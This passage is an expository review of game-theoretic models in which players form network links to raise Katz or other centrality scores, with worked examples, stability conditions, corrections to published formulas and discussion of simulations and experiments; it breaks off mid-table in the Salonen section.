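Tatko and Griffin (2012), in *Game Theoretic Formation of a Centrality Based Network*, studied players who want a share. Player i's payoff is

R × (m − 1) × K_i − γ × (number of i's links)

The number of players in i's component, which consists of i and everyone i can reach, is m, and K_i is i's Katz centrality divided by the component's total. R is a reward, and γ is the cost of a link to each of the two players it joins. The factor m − 1 favours large components. For example, two players linked only to each other each have half of their component's centrality and earn R/2 − γ, while an isolated player earns nothing.

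In the complete network of n players, everybody's share is 1/n. Suppose that two players cut the link between them. Let b be one plus the Katz centrality, as before, with b_s for each of these two and b_u for each untouched player. Then:

- b_s = 1 + (n − 2)α b_u
- b_u = 1 + 2α b_s + (n − 3)α b_u

Solving these and subtracting 1 gives Katz scores in the proportions (n − 2)(1 + 2α) for each of the two and (n − 1) + 2(n − 2)α for each of the others. The total, in the same units, is (n − 2)(2nα + n + 1), so each of the two has a share of

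(1 + 2α)/(2nα + n + 1)

This is less than 1/n by 1/(n(2nα + n + 1)). Cutting the link saves γ and loses R(n − 1) times this difference, so the complete network survives if

(n − 1)/(n(2nα + n + 1)) > γ/R

With n = 100 and α = 0.0075, the values in Tatko and Griffin's simulations, the left-hand side is about 0.0097, so the complete network is stable only if a link costs less than 1% of the reward. The limit falls as the group grows. If a link costs 5% of the reward and α is the same, the complete network is stable with 17 players but not with 18.

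Tatko and Griffin's formula for the untouched players' share has the wrong numerator. They print (2n − 2)α + n, but the calculation above gives (2n − 4)α + n − 1. With five players and α = 0.1, the printed shares add up to 1.17 instead of 1. The error does not affect the stability condition, which uses only the share of the two players who cut their link.

### Why a star needs a discount

A star of n players is pairwise stable if it passes three tests, in which the hub pays ζ per link and each outer player pays δ:

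- The hub keeps every link if ζ/R < (1 + α)(2 + α)/((nα + 2)((n − 1)α + 2)).
- An outer player keeps its link if δ/R < (1 + (n − 1)α)/(nα + 2).
- Two outer players do not link to each other if δ/R is more than n − 1 times the resulting increase in their shares. Their new share would be (2 + (n − 1)α − (n − 3)α²)/(2n + 6α + n(n − 3)α(1 − α)).

With R = 1, n = 100 and α = 0.0075, the hub's cost must be below 0.268 and the outer players' cost must be between 0.362 and 0.634. No single cost works for both, because a cost low enough for the hub to keep its 99 links is also low enough for the outer players to link to each other. Tatko and Griffin therefore give the hub a lower cost, which they compare to a tax break.

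### What the rivalry costs

In the simulations, 100 players start without links. The computer repeatedly picks a random pair and adds a link if both would gain, or removes one if either would gain, until no such change is left. With R = 1, α = 0.0075 and a cost of 0.25, the result was one large component and several small ones. Players had 3.56 links on average, and their total payoff was 7.50.

This total is very low for 100 players. The shares in a component add up to 1, so the total benefit to its m members is m − 1 however they arrange their links. Over the whole network, the total benefit is the number of players minus the number of components. The maximum is therefore 99, which any connected network achieves.

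A tree connects all the players with the fewest links, so it has the lowest total link cost. With 100 players it has 99 links, and each costs 0.5 in total because both ends pay, so the total payoff would be 99 − 49.5 = 49.5. The simulated network had 178 links, which cost 89. A payoff of 7.50 would then require a benefit of 96.5, but the formula gives only whole numbers, so the printed link count and payoff are slightly inconsistent. About 80 of the links added nothing to the total, because each moved part of the benefit from other players to the two who made it.

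At this α, a player's share is close to its number of links divided by everybody's, so players compete almost entirely over their number of links. If everybody has 3.56 links, each extra step multiplies the weight of the walks by 0.0075 × 3.56 ≈ 0.027, and indirect walks add only about 3% to the scores. (They matter much more around a large hub. In a star of 100, they raise an outer player's score by about 75%.) In a connected network of 100 where everybody has three links, a fourth raises a player's share from 3/300 to 4/302, which is worth 0.32. If everybody has four links, the fourth is worth only 0.24, and players would cut it to save 0.25. The average should therefore settle between three and four, as it did.

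A lower link cost would not help the players. At a cost of 0.05, the same calculation gives an average of between 19 and 20 links, and the total cost is again between 95 and 100, about equal to the total benefit.

Tatko and Griffin then gave five players a discounted link cost of 0.20. These players became hubs, the average number of links per player fell to 3.42, and the total payoff rose by 10.95 to 18.45. Tatko and Griffin conclude that such incentives raise welfare, including that of some players without a discount. But at full price the network's 171 links would cost 85.5, and the total benefit cannot exceed 99, so the payoff without the discount would be at most 13.5. At least 4.95 of the rise is therefore the discount itself, which somebody would have to pay for. The totals before and after the discount also each come from a single example network.

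The model's stated objective also does not quite match its formula. Tatko and Griffin describe K_i as the probability that a random walk lands on player i. In an undirected network, that probability is proportional to the player's number of links, as in Seeley's index. The Katz share approaches it only when indirect walks have very little weight.

### Which score do the players want?

Istrate and Bonchiş (2022), in *Being Central on the Cheap*, ask how the networks that form depend on the centrality score. Each player's payoff is their own score, rather than a share of a component's total, and they pay a cost for each link. Istrate and Bonchiş look for asymptotically pairwise stable networks, meaning those that are pairwise stable at every sufficiently small positive cost.

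For Katz centrality the only such network is the complete one. A new link raises the score of each end by at least α, so at any cost below α every missing link benefits both ends and nobody wants to cut one. The same result holds for every score that always rises when a player gains a link, but other scores lead to very different networks:

| Score | Stable networks when links cost almost nothing |
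|---|---|
| Katz, degree, decay, harmonic | the complete network |
| Closeness | separate groups, each completely linked inside |
| Shapley-type score | isolated players and complete groups of very different sizes |
| Banzhaf-type score | the empty network |
| Betweenness | isolated players and at most one connected group, in which nobody is more than two links from anybody else |
| Eigenvector centrality | the complete network (a conjecture from simulations) |

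Decay centrality is the benefit in the connections model, and harmonic centrality is the sum of the reciprocals of a player's distances to the others. Closeness here is the reciprocal of a player's total distance to the members of its own component. A link to another component increases that total, so players refuse it, but they want every link inside their own component.

The Shapley-type score starts from the number of people that a set of players can reach in at most one link, and divides the credit among the players. A player's score is the sum of 1/(d + 1) over itself and its neighbours, where d is each one's number of links. A neighbour with many links therefore contributes little, and adding a link slightly lowers the player's own term. A player with e links gains from a new neighbour with d links only if d + 2 is less than (e + 1)(e + 2). Members of a complete group of three have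 two links each, so they accept a partner with nine links but refuse one with ten. Such a group can therefore exist next to a complete group of 11, but would start linking to a complete group of ten. Under the Banzhaf-type score, which divides the credit by a different rule, a link never benefits both of its players.

Players who want high betweenness centrality cut links that carry no shortest path from anyone else, so the complete network is unstable. In a stable network, two players in the connected group are linked exactly when each has another neighbour that the other lacks. A ring of four players meets this condition.

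PageRank does not always rise with a new link in an undirected network, although Istrate and Bonchiş also list it among the scores that do. In a directed network, a player's PageRank rises when someone else links to it, but an undirected link also makes the player divide its own vote among more neighbours. Suppose three people stand in a line and a separate group of four all know each other. With β = 0.85, the middle person in the line has a PageRank of 0.208. A link to one of the four lowers it to 0.195, because part of the middle person's vote, which used to come back through the two ends, now goes to the other group. The proof for increasing scores therefore does not cover PageRank.

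A small change in the payoff removes the prediction. If each player has a target beyond which a higher score is worth nothing to it, any network can be stable, provided that a new link always raises the score. This happens when each player's target equals its current score. No player wants another link, because the link would cost something and bring nothing, and no player wants to cut one, because its score would fall below the target. For example, five colleagues in a ring will stay in a ring if they are satisfied with the Katz centrality it gives them. An observer who sees a sparse network therefore cannot tell whether its members find links costly or have all the influence they want.

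### When links are not almost free

The Katz score has increasing returns, so at higher costs more than one network can be stable. Suppose there are four players, α = 0.25, and each player's payoff is its Katz centrality minus the cost of its links. The first link between two isolated players adds 0.33 to each one's score, while the last link in the complete network raises the score of each player it joins from 1.5 to 3. At any cost per link between 0.33 and 1.5, both the empty and the complete network are pairwise stable.

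In the upper part of this range, the complete network is pairwise stable only because the definition considers cutting one link at a time. At a cost of 1.2 per link, each player in the complete network has a score of 3 and total link costs of 3.6. Cutting one link would save 1.2 but lower the player's score by 1.5. Cutting all three would raise the player's payoff from −0.6 to 0. If players may cut several links at once, the complete network is stable only up to a cost of 1 per link.

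The requirement of consent matters most for networks with hubs. *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement, so one player can create an undirected link by paying for it, and both ends benefit. The payoff is the Katz score, or another sum of walks whose weights do not increase with length, minus a fixed cost per link. The paper proves that every Nash equilibrium is a core-periphery network, in which each core member is linked to everybody and the other players are linked only to the core. The empty network, the star and the complete network are special cases, in which the core contains no players, one player and all players respectively. Core-periphery networks form because a link to a well-linked player opens many short walks at once, which makes it the best link to add.

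For example, in a star of ten players with α = 0.1, the hub has a score of 1.088 and each outer player has 0.209. If the outer players pay for the links, the star is an equilibrium at link costs between 0.153 and 0.209. At higher costs, an outer player would drop its link, and at lower costs, it would link to all the other outer players and join the core.

If links need consent and both ends pay, the same star is not stable at any link cost. The hub gains only 0.131 from its ninth neighbour, who brings it no further contacts, so it cuts that link if the cost is above 0.131. Two outer players each gain 0.138 by linking to each other, so they do so if the cost is below 0.138.

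Arieli and colleagues also prove that the network with the highest total payoff is always either empty or complete, because total Katz centrality per link is higher in denser networks. In the example with four players and α = 0.25, it is 0.92 in a star, 1.4 in the complete network without one link, and 2 in the complete network. So if links are worth their cost in any network, they are worth even more in the complete one.

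### Choosing links and effort

In the effort game the equilibrium payoff is (1 + c)²/2, so an increase in the score is worth more to a player whose score is already high. This can make a hub willing to bear the cost of its links.

In a star of ten players, again with α = 0.1, the hub's ninth link is now worth 0.266 to it, an outer player's only link is worth 0.231, and a link between two outer players would be worth 0.176 to each. If every player pays the same cost for each of their links, the star is therefore pairwise stable when that cost is between 0.176 and 0.231. If the hub can also cut all nine links at once, the upper limit falls to 0.187, the average value of those links to the hub.

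At a link cost of 0.18, the empty network, the star and the complete network are all stable, even if players may cut several links at once. A player earns 0.50 in the empty network and 48.4 in the complete network. In the star, the hub earns 0.56 and the other players earn about 0.55. Players could get stuck in the empty network or the star, even though they would all earn far more in the complete network, because no pair can reach it by adding a single link.

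The star is a nested split graph, or nested network. In a nested network, if player A has at least as many links as player B, then A is linked to all of B's neighbours other than A. The line 1–2–3–4 is not nested, because players 2 and 3 have two links each but only player 2 is linked to player 1. Every core-periphery network in the strict sense of Arieli and colleagues is nested, but a nested network can have more than two levels.

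König, Tessone and Zenou (2010), in *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation with Strategic Interactions*, explain how such networks can arise. In their model, agents play the effort game on the current network, and then one randomly chosen agent's links change:

1. With probability p, the agent adds the link that raises its equilibrium payoff the most, if the partner also has no better option.
2. With probability 1 − p, the agent loses the link that is worth the least to it.

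They prove that a process that starts with no links produces a nested network at every step. In a nested network, everybody's neighbours are the top of the same ranking by number of links, and agents differ only in how far down the ranking their links go. Agents with more links also have higher Katz centrality, so an agent's best new partner is always the best-linked agent it is not yet linked to, and the first link it loses is to its least-linked neighbour. These changes keep the network nested. The chosen partner always agrees to the link, because no one else still unlinked to that partner has more links than the agent.

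For example, suppose agent 1 has links to agents 2, 3 and 4, and agent 5 has none. If agent 5 gets the chance to add a link, it chooses agent 1. If agent 4 gets the chance, it chooses agent 2 or 3, which have one link each, over agent 5. Popular agents are the first to gain links and the last to lose them, so differences in popularity reinforce themselves.

The prediction is strong. Ignoring who holds which position, ten agents can form only 2⁹ = 512 nested networks, out of about 12 million possible networks. The process also settles into one long-run distribution over them. For a large number of agents and p below 1/2, the expected share of agents with d links, among the sparsely linked majority, is

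(1 − 2p)/(1 − p) × (p/(1 − p))^d

With p = 0.25, two thirds of the agents have no links and two ninths have one. Around p = 1/2, the network changes abruptly from a few hubs surrounded by sparsely linked agents to one where most links exist. The long-run network for p = 0.75 is the complement of the one for p = 0.25, with links where the other has none.

This result depends heavily on the decay of links. Links are free in the basic model and always raise the payoff, so without decay the agents would form the complete network. König, Tessone and Zenou (2012), in *Nestedness in Networks*, extend the model by giving each link a random lifetime, which is longer for more valuable links, and adding mistakes to the choice of partner. As the mistakes become rare, the networks that persist are again nested. They report that the result also holds when links have a moderate cost, and that a nested stable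 network still exists if agents look ahead.

They also argue that agents who sought degree, closeness or betweenness instead would form the same networks, because these scores rank the members of a nested network in the same order, though betweenness may rank some members equally. This ranking determines which partner an agent would choose, but not whether it would want a link at all. Istrate and Bonchiş found that agents who want closeness refuse links to other groups, and agents who want betweenness cut links that carry no traffic.

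### Rivalry, inheritance and mismatched effort

General rivalry can undo this hierarchy. Joshi and Mahmud study the effort game when links are costly and need consent, and a player may cut several links at once. If neighbours help each other and rivalry is absent or weak, the stable network is empty, complete or nested. For a small α, it may also consist of one complete group and some isolated players.

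But if the rivalry is strong enough, everybody has the same number of links. A link to a central player sets off more extra effort across the network than a link to a peripheral one, which hurts both linked players when everyone competes. Peripheral players then gain more from a new link than central ones, so a network where some players have more links than others cannot last. If neighbours harm each other, nobody forms links.

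Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan (2014) prove that, when neighbours' efforts reinforce each other, the networks a planner would choose to maximise total payoff are also nested for a wide range of link costs. This is consistent with the result of Arieli and colleagues, since the empty and complete networks are both nested.

An inherited network can determine who has the most links in a new one. In *Network Formation with Multigraphs and Strategic Complementarities*, Joshi, Mahmud and Sarangi (2019) study players who start with a fixed social network and form a business network, where effort in one makes effort in the other more rewarding. If the social network is nested, the business network is empty, complete or nested, and those with the most social links also have the most business links. If everybody inherits the same centrality, the business network is empty or complete. The advantage can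 reverse if effort in one network makes effort in the other less rewarding. In one case, the members of a well-linked social group form no business links, and the people outside it form all of them.

Nested networks also depend on the assumption that hard-working players want more links. *Games on Endogenous Networks* classifies games by whether harder work makes a player a more attractive neighbour and whether it makes the player want more links. If harder work has both effects or neither, stable networks are nested. If it has only one, the players form overlapping groups, in which each player is linked to everybody whose effort is close enough to its own.

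In the version of the effort game where each link makes effort more costly, the link between i and j adds α x_i x_j − x_i²/2 to i's payoff, so i wants it only if i's effort is at most 2α times j's. When α = 1, no player keeps a neighbour who works less than half as hard as they do.

The paper applies this to an experiment by Carrell and colleagues at the US Air Force Academy. They placed weaker first-year cadets in squadrons with more strong students, expecting the contact to help, but the weaker cadets' results got worse. In the model, replacing one middling student with a strong one helps the weak students, because the whole group stays linked. Replacing several removes the students who connected the strong and the weak, and the group splits into a strong clique and a weak one. Estimates of peer effects that assume a fixed network would miss this.

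Horvath (2024), in *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, tested the basic game in an online experiment where groups of five or nine people chose their effort and their links in each of 30 periods. A link needed no consent, and only the player who started it paid. In equilibrium, the network is complete if links are cheap, empty if they are expensive, and nested in between. Horvath cites a proof by Hiller that this general structure is the same when links need consent, although the costs that separate the three cases differ.

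The complete network was an equilibrium and the most profitable network in every version of the experiment. In the last ten periods, groups of five formed it 25.3% of the time when links were cheap and 18.7% when they were expensive, and groups of nine never formed it. Groups formed about 60–80% of the possible links, and lower link costs did not significantly increase the number.

In most versions, participants worked harder than the equilibrium level for their network, but they lost more from the missing links than they gained from the extra effort. Groups of five earned about 65% of what they would have earned in the complete network, and groups of nine in a comparable version earned 33.6%.

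Most of the missing links would have been profitable, but participants did not form significantly more links when told exactly what each one was worth. They linked to the hardest workers in their group and ignored the rest, even when linking to the others was also profitable. Like the agents in König and colleagues' model, they preferred to link to those at the top of the ranking, but they stopped before forming all the profitable links.

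## Which networks form when each agent divides a fixed budget among its links?

When each link has a low cost, agents who want a high Katz score form the complete network. In the game that Balaji R and colleagues study, agents instead divide a fixed budget among their links, and the network tends to be sparse. An agent never needs more than one link, and in the simplest case everybody links to the agent with the largest budget.

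### The rules and the budgets

Each agent i divides a budget B_i among its outgoing links, putting weight A_ij on agent j. It may link only to agents on a fixed, non-empty list of permitted neighbours, which represents limits such as distance or existing acquaintance. The list may include the agent itself, which allows a self-link. Each agent's payoff is the broadcast form of its Katz centrality.

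The game needs no separate attenuation parameter, because multiplying every budget by α and then setting α to 1 leaves the Katz scores unchanged. Katz centrality gives a walk from i through j to k the weight α² × A_ij × A_jk, which equals (αA_ij) × (αA_jk). For example, if three agents have 10, 8 and 4 hours a week to spend on others and α is 0.05 per hour, their budgets become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2.

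Balaji R and colleagues require every budget to be below 1 after this step. If B is the largest budget, the walks of k links from any agent then have a total weight of at most B^k, so no score can exceed B/(1 − B). They say that the requirement loses no generality. That is true if agents may link to themselves, because an agent with a budget of 1 could spend it all on itself and have an infinite score. Without self-links, the requirement excludes a few harmless cases. For example, two agents with budgets of 2 and 0.1 who can link only to each other have finite scores of 2.75 and 0.375, because each round trip multiplies a walk's weight by 0.2.

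### What one agent should do

With α = 1, the recursion for the broadcast form is

c_i = sum over j of A_ij (1 + c_j)

An agent may not be able to choose well just by picking the neighbour with the highest score, because that score can depend on the agent's own choice when walks from the neighbour return to the agent.

To separate the two effects, follow each walk from j until it first arrives at i. Let u_j be the total weight of the walks from j that never reach i, including the walk of length zero. Let q_j be the total weight of the walks from j that stop at their first arrival at i. Every other walk from j consists of a first arrival at i followed by a walk that leaves i, so

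1 + c_j = u_j + q_j (1 + c_i)

Neither u_j nor q_j depends on the links that i makes. (For a self-link, u is 0 and q is 1.) Putting this into the recursion and solving for c_i gives the payoff as a ratio:

c_i = [sum over j of A_ij (u_j + q_j)] / [1 − sum over j of A_ij q_j]

Feedback enters through the denominator. The more weight i puts on neighbours whose walks return to i, the smaller the denominator and the higher i's score.

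Suppose that nobody may link to themselves, that agents 1 and 3 in the example both spend everything on agent 2, and that agent 2 is about to choose. For agent 1, u is 1 and q is 0.5. For agent 3, u is 1 and q is 0.2. Agent 2 has a budget of 0.4, and its options include:

- everything on agent 1: 0.4 × 1.5 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75
- everything on agent 3: 0.4 × 1.2 / (1 − 0.08) = 0.52
- half on each: (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.2) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.04) = 0.63

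Mixing gives a score between the other two, and this is true in general. Let m be the highest score that i can get by spending everything on one neighbour. For every permitted neighbour j, then, B_i(u_j + q_j)/(1 − B_i q_j) is at most m, which rearranges to

B_i (u_j + q_j) + m B_i q_j ≤ m

A mixed allocation gives each neighbour a fraction of the budget. Multiplying each neighbour's inequality by that fraction and adding the results shows that the numerator of the payoff is at most m times the denominator. The payoff is therefore at most m, so putting the whole budget on one well-chosen neighbour is always a best response. Balaji R and colleagues reach the same result by a change of variables that turns the ratio into a weighted sum.

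The equation for 1 + c_j also implies that if i's score rises by 1, j's score rises by q_j. Since q_j is never negative, an agent that improves its own score never lowers anyone else's. Balaji R and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

### How an agent can tell that it has nothing to gain

Balaji R and colleagues prove that a new allocation raises i's score exactly when it raises the sum of A_ij (1 + c_j), with every c_j held at its current value. So i can gain if it has unspent budget, or if it spends anything on one neighbour while another permitted neighbour has a higher score. It has nothing to gain when its whole budget goes to its highest-scoring neighbours, and its score is then

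c_i = B_i × (1 + the highest c among i's permitted neighbours)

They add that an agent's best response is the same as its best response to the current scores. This correctly tests whether the agent can gain by changing its links, but it can fail to find the best response. Suppose that an agent with a budget of 0.8 has spent nothing. One neighbour spends 0.5 on itself and scores 1, and another spends 0.9 on the agent and scores 0.9. Spending the whole budget on the higher scorer gives the agent a score of 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6. Spending it on the other neighbour gives 5.43, because walks then go back and forth between the two. An agent that chose the higher scorer could correct this at its next turn, since the other neighbour's score would have risen to 2.34.

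### One set of scores, many networks

A network is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the equation c_i = B_i (1 + highest neighbour's c) holds for every agent. Only one list of scores can satisfy all these equations. Suppose there were two, and let D be the largest difference between any agent's two scores. The highest score among i's neighbours would then differ by at most D between the lists, so i's own score would differ by at most B_i × D. For the agent whose scores differ by D, this means that D is at most B_i × D. Since B_i is below 1, D must be 0.

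The same argument lets us calculate the scores by putting any starting list into the right-hand sides of the equations and repeating with the results. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most B, so the list converges to the solution.

An equilibrium network also always exists. Suppose each agent spends its whole budget on one link, to a permitted neighbour with the highest score in the solution. The solution then satisfies the Katz recursion for this network, so its scores are the network's actual scores, and no agent can gain by switching.

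In the example without self-links, agents 1 and 2 link to each other and agent 3 links to agent 1. The scores satisfy c_1 = 0.5 (1 + c_2), c_2 = 0.4 (1 + c_1) and c_3 = 0.2 (1 + c_1), which gives 0.875, 0.75 and 0.375. This network is the only equilibrium. If agent 2's budget were also 0.5, agents 1 and 2 would tie, and agent 3 could link to either or split its budget between them in any proportion. All of these networks would be equilibria with the same scores.

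### How the agents reach equilibrium

Best-response dynamics lead to the equilibrium scores as long as every agent keeps getting turns. In the example without self-links, the process might begin with no links and run as follows:

| Move | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 links to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 links to 3 | 0 | 0.522 | 0.304 |
| Agent 1 links to 2 | 0.761 | 0.522 | 0.304 |
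| Agent 2 switches to 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Agent 3 switches to 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Agent 2 first chooses agent 3, which has the smallest budget, because only agent 3 has a link at that point. When agent 2 later switches to agent 1, all three scores rise.

The scores converge because no move lowers any score and no score can exceed B/(1 − B). Each agent's equation holds exactly right after that agent moves, and every agent keeps moving, so all the equations hold in the limit. Only the equilibrium scores satisfy them all. The network may never settle, because an agent with tied neighbours can keep shifting its budget between them.

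The process also converges quickly if budgets are small. When an agent moves, the distance between its score and its equilibrium score becomes at most B times the largest such distance in the group. So each round in which everyone moves at least once multiplies the largest distance by at most B. With B = 0.5, ten rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold. With B = 0.9, ten rounds are only guaranteed to reduce it by about two thirds.

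Balaji R and colleagues also outline a version that stops after a finite number of moves. Only agents who can gain take turns, and each puts its whole budget on one neighbour. Every move raises somebody's score and lowers nobody's, so no network can occur twice, and the number of such networks is finite. By the same reasoning, less sophisticated agents, who move their whole budget to the permitted neighbour with the highest current score, also reach an equilibrium, because each move raises the agent's score unless the agent already has nothing to gain. These agents need to know their neighbours' scores but not the rest of the network.

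### The best single walk

The equilibrium equation has a simple reading. If i's best neighbour is j, whose best neighbour is k, then replacing each score in turn gives

c_i = B_i + B_i B_j + B_i B_j B_k + …

This is the value of one endless walk, with the budgets multiplied along the way. Because each agent on the walk picks its best neighbour, no other permitted walk from i has a higher value. In the example without self-links, agent 3's best walk goes to agent 1 and then alternates between agents 1 and 2. Its value is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.008 + … = 0.375.

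The score c_i also solves a route-planning problem. A traveller starts at agent i, moves on from each agent with a probability equal to that agent's budget, and otherwise stops for good. The score is the most steps the traveller can expect to take by choosing the best route. Katz centrality normally adds up walks over every route, but when agents choose their own links, the score depends on a single route.

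Every agent's equilibrium score is also the highest it can have in any network that the budgets and permitted links allow. In any such network, agent i spends at most B_i, and each unit of weight adds at most 1 + the highest neighbour's score, so c_i is at most B_i × (1 + the highest neighbour's score). Suppose that some agents scored above their equilibrium scores, and let i be the agent with the largest excess, E. Its neighbours' scores would be at most E above their equilibrium values, so its own excess would be at most B_i × E, which is less than E, a contradiction.

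Self-interest therefore does not lower the group's total score. A planner who could choose every link would choose an equilibrium, whether to maximize the total score or one particular agent's score. This is because every agent j either wants i's score to be as high as possible or does not care, so nobody disagrees about what i should do.

In many games with budgets, the equilibria do not maximize total utility. *A model of weighted network formation* (Baumann, 2021) gives an example in which each agent divides a limited resource between private use and links, and a link has value only if both sides invest in it. Suppose each side's benefit from a link is proportional to √(xy), where x and y are the two investments. When x = y, an extra unit from one agent benefits both sides equally, but that agent counts only its own gain. Agents who invest equally in each other therefore keep too much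 for themselves. In the Katz game, an agent gains nothing from budget it keeps, so private use does not compete with links.

### Why the proportional result needs self-links

If everyone may link to everyone, Balaji R and colleagues prove that each agent's equilibrium score is

c_i = B_i / (1 − B)

where B is again the largest budget. All agents spend everything on agents who have this largest budget. With budgets of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, exactly twice the budgets.

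The theorem is about a complete network, a term that usually leaves out self-links, but the proof lets each agent choose itself. Without self-links, the scores are 0.875, 0.75 and 0.375, which are 1.75, 1.875 and 1.875 times the budgets. Agent 1 gets less per unit of budget than the others because it cannot link to the best agent, which is itself. In general, if B_1 is the largest budget and B_2 the next largest, the scores without self-links are

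- c_1 = B_1 (1 + B_2) / (1 − B_1 B_2)
- c_i = B_i (1 + B_1) / (1 − B_1 B_2) for everybody else

The order still follows the budgets. The proportional formula also holds without self-links if at least two agents share the largest budget, because they can link to each other.

This happened to be the case in one of the two simulations that Balaji R and colleagues ran, each with ten agents who moved in random order. Everyone could link to everyone, and three agents shared the largest budget:

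| Agents | Budget | Equilibrium score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.83 | 4.77 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 0.69 | 3.98 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

Each agent's score is about 5.77 times its budget. The three richest agents made self-links, but the scores would have been the same without them.

So when agents can link to anyone, the Katz score ranks them in the same order as their budgets. Counting walks affects only the size of the scores, and a larger budget for one agent can raise everyone's score. In the three-agent example with self-links allowed, raising agent 1's budget from 0.5 to 0.6 raises each agent's score from 2 to 2.5 times that agent's budget. Raising agent 2's budget would increase only agent 2's score, as long as that budget stayed below agent 1's.

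If one agent has the largest budget, the others form a star around it. They link to this agent because its score is high. Balaji R and colleagues reverse the causation when they write that the agent "consequently has the highest centrality". The broadcast form counts walks that leave an agent, so links that arrive at the hub do not raise its score by themselves. Agent 1, the hub, spends 0.5 on itself and scores 1 even if the others spend nothing.

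### Hierarchies when agents cannot reach everyone

When each agent may link only to certain agents, its score depends on both its budget and whom it can reach. If every agent may link to itself, none links to an agent with a lower score than its own, because a self-link would be better. Each link therefore leads to an agent with an equal or higher score, so the network is a hierarchy.

All agents on a loop of links have the same score and the same budget. Their scores are equal because no agent links to someone with a lower score and the loop ends where it began. Their budgets are then equal too, because each agent's score is its budget times (1 + the next agent's score). Balaji R and colleagues state this result for any group in which everyone can reach everyone else by following links. If a group of two or more also links to outsiders, those outsiders have the same score and budget as its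 members. Only an agent that is not on a loop with others can link to someone with a higher score.

The hierarchy ranks agents by score, so an agent may link to another with a smaller budget. For example, an agent with a budget of 0.9 that links to itself scores 9. A second agent has a budget of 0.2 but may link to the first, so it scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. A third agent has a budget of 0.5 and may link only to itself, for a score of 1, or to the second agent, for a score of 1.5. It links to the second agent, which has less than half its budget but a higher score because it can link to the first.

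Without self-links the hierarchy is weaker. Suppose that whenever i may link to j, j may also link to i. Each agent on a loop could then link back to the agent before it, so it links forward only if the next agent's score is at least as high as the previous agent's. Scores therefore cannot fall over two steps along a loop. If the loop has an odd number of agents, going round in steps of two visits everyone, so all scores and budgets are equal. If the number is even, only every other agent must have the same score and budget, so agents 1 and 2 in the example can link to each other with budgets of 0.5 and 0.4.

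The other simulation shows how much access matters. The ten agents had limited lists of permitted neighbours and could all link to themselves.

| Agents | Budget | Equilibrium score | Where the budget goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.89 | 7.82 | themselves and one another |
| 10 | 0.86 | 7.57 | agents 1 and 3 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 0.30 | 2.64 | one of agents 1 to 3 each |
| 4 and 6 | 0.17 | 1.51 | agents 2 and 3 |
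| 5 | 0.17 | 0.62 | agent 9 |

Agents 4, 5 and 6 have the same budget, but agent 5 scores less than half as much as the other two because the best contact it can link to is agent 9. Six of the ten agents receive no links, including agent 10, whose score is almost the highest.

Both simulations matched the theorems, and no agent's score ever fell. This checks the mathematics but does not show that real people or firms would behave this way.

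### How much depends on the assumptions

Links in this game use up budget but do not otherwise reduce an agent's payoff. If each unit of weight also reduced the payoff by a fixed amount below 1, agents would still spend their whole budgets, because each extra unit adds at least 1 to the score. A fixed deduction for each link, as in the game of Arieli and colleagues, would rule out equilibria in which agents split their budgets among tied neighbours. Equilibria with one link per agent would survive if the deduction was below every agent's score, which means below 0.375 in the example without self-links. Above 0.375, agent 3 would drop its link, and the other scores would stay the same because no other agent's walks pass through agent 3.

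The agents do not compete either. But if they wanted a share of the total score, as Tatko and Griffin's players do, their best responses would be the same. The equation for 1 + c_j can be rewritten as

c_j = q_j c_i + (u_j + q_j − 1)

The amount in brackets is never negative and does not depend on i's choice. So if i raises its score by 10%, no other agent's score rises by more than 10%, and i's share of the total cannot fall.

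A more serious omission is that agents don't compete for the attention of those they link to. In the simulation with limited lists, five other agents put weight on agent 3, and each has as much influence over it as if it were the only one. An advertiser or lobbyist would expect a target to be harder to influence when others are also trying. The convergence proof and the no-loss result both require that agents can improve their own scores without harming anyone, which would no longer be true if influence over an agent fell as others spent more on it.

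The payoff also counts self-investment as influence. When agents in the three-agent example may link to themselves, agent 1 spends its whole budget on itself and has the highest score, although it influences nobody else. Forbidding self-links reduces the problem but does not remove it, because 0.25 of agent 1's score of 0.875 then comes from influence that returns to it through agent 2. The other 0.625 comes from its influence over agent 2. A self-link could stand for training or saving, which may make an agent more influential later, but then it should raise the agent's effect on others, and in this model it does not.

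Finally, agents choose a single link because returns are constant. Ten hours with one person count for twice as much as five, so an agent never gains by giving time to a second-best contact. If the first hour with each person were worth more than the tenth, agents would spread their time over several people.

### Salonen's game of mutual investment

Istrate and Bonchiş had already used the Katz score as a payoff, so Balaji R and colleagues' description of their game as the first to model network formation for Katz centrality maximization is too broad. Baumann also mentions a 2006 game by Rogers in which agents invest in links to gain status, which rises with the status of those they link to. The limit that Balaji R and colleagues place on whom each agent may choose seems to be new.

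In *Equilibria and centrality in link formation games*, Salonen (2016) studies players who decide how much to invest in one another but do not seek centrality. The players all agree on how valuable each of them is as a friend, and Salonen asks whether centrality scores recover this common valuation. In the closely related model of *Reciprocal Equilibria in Link Formation Games* (Salonen, 2015), each player divides one unit of effort among the others and private use. A link benefits its two players only if both invest in it, and friends of friends bring no benefit.

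Which networks form depends on how fast the returns to investment fall. If the benefit that player i gets from player j is j's value times the product of the two investments, and private use is not worth too much, the players with the highest value have the lowest Katz-Bonacich centrality, eigenvector centrality and total weight of incoming links.

For example, suppose that three players have values of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, and private use is worth nothing. In the equilibrium where everybody invests in everybody, the efforts are:

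| | to player 1 | to player 2 | to player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from player 1 (value 1.2) | – | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| from player 2 (value 1) | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| from player 3 (value 0.8) | 0.375 | 0.625 | – |
| Total received | 0.675 | 1.042 | 1.283 |

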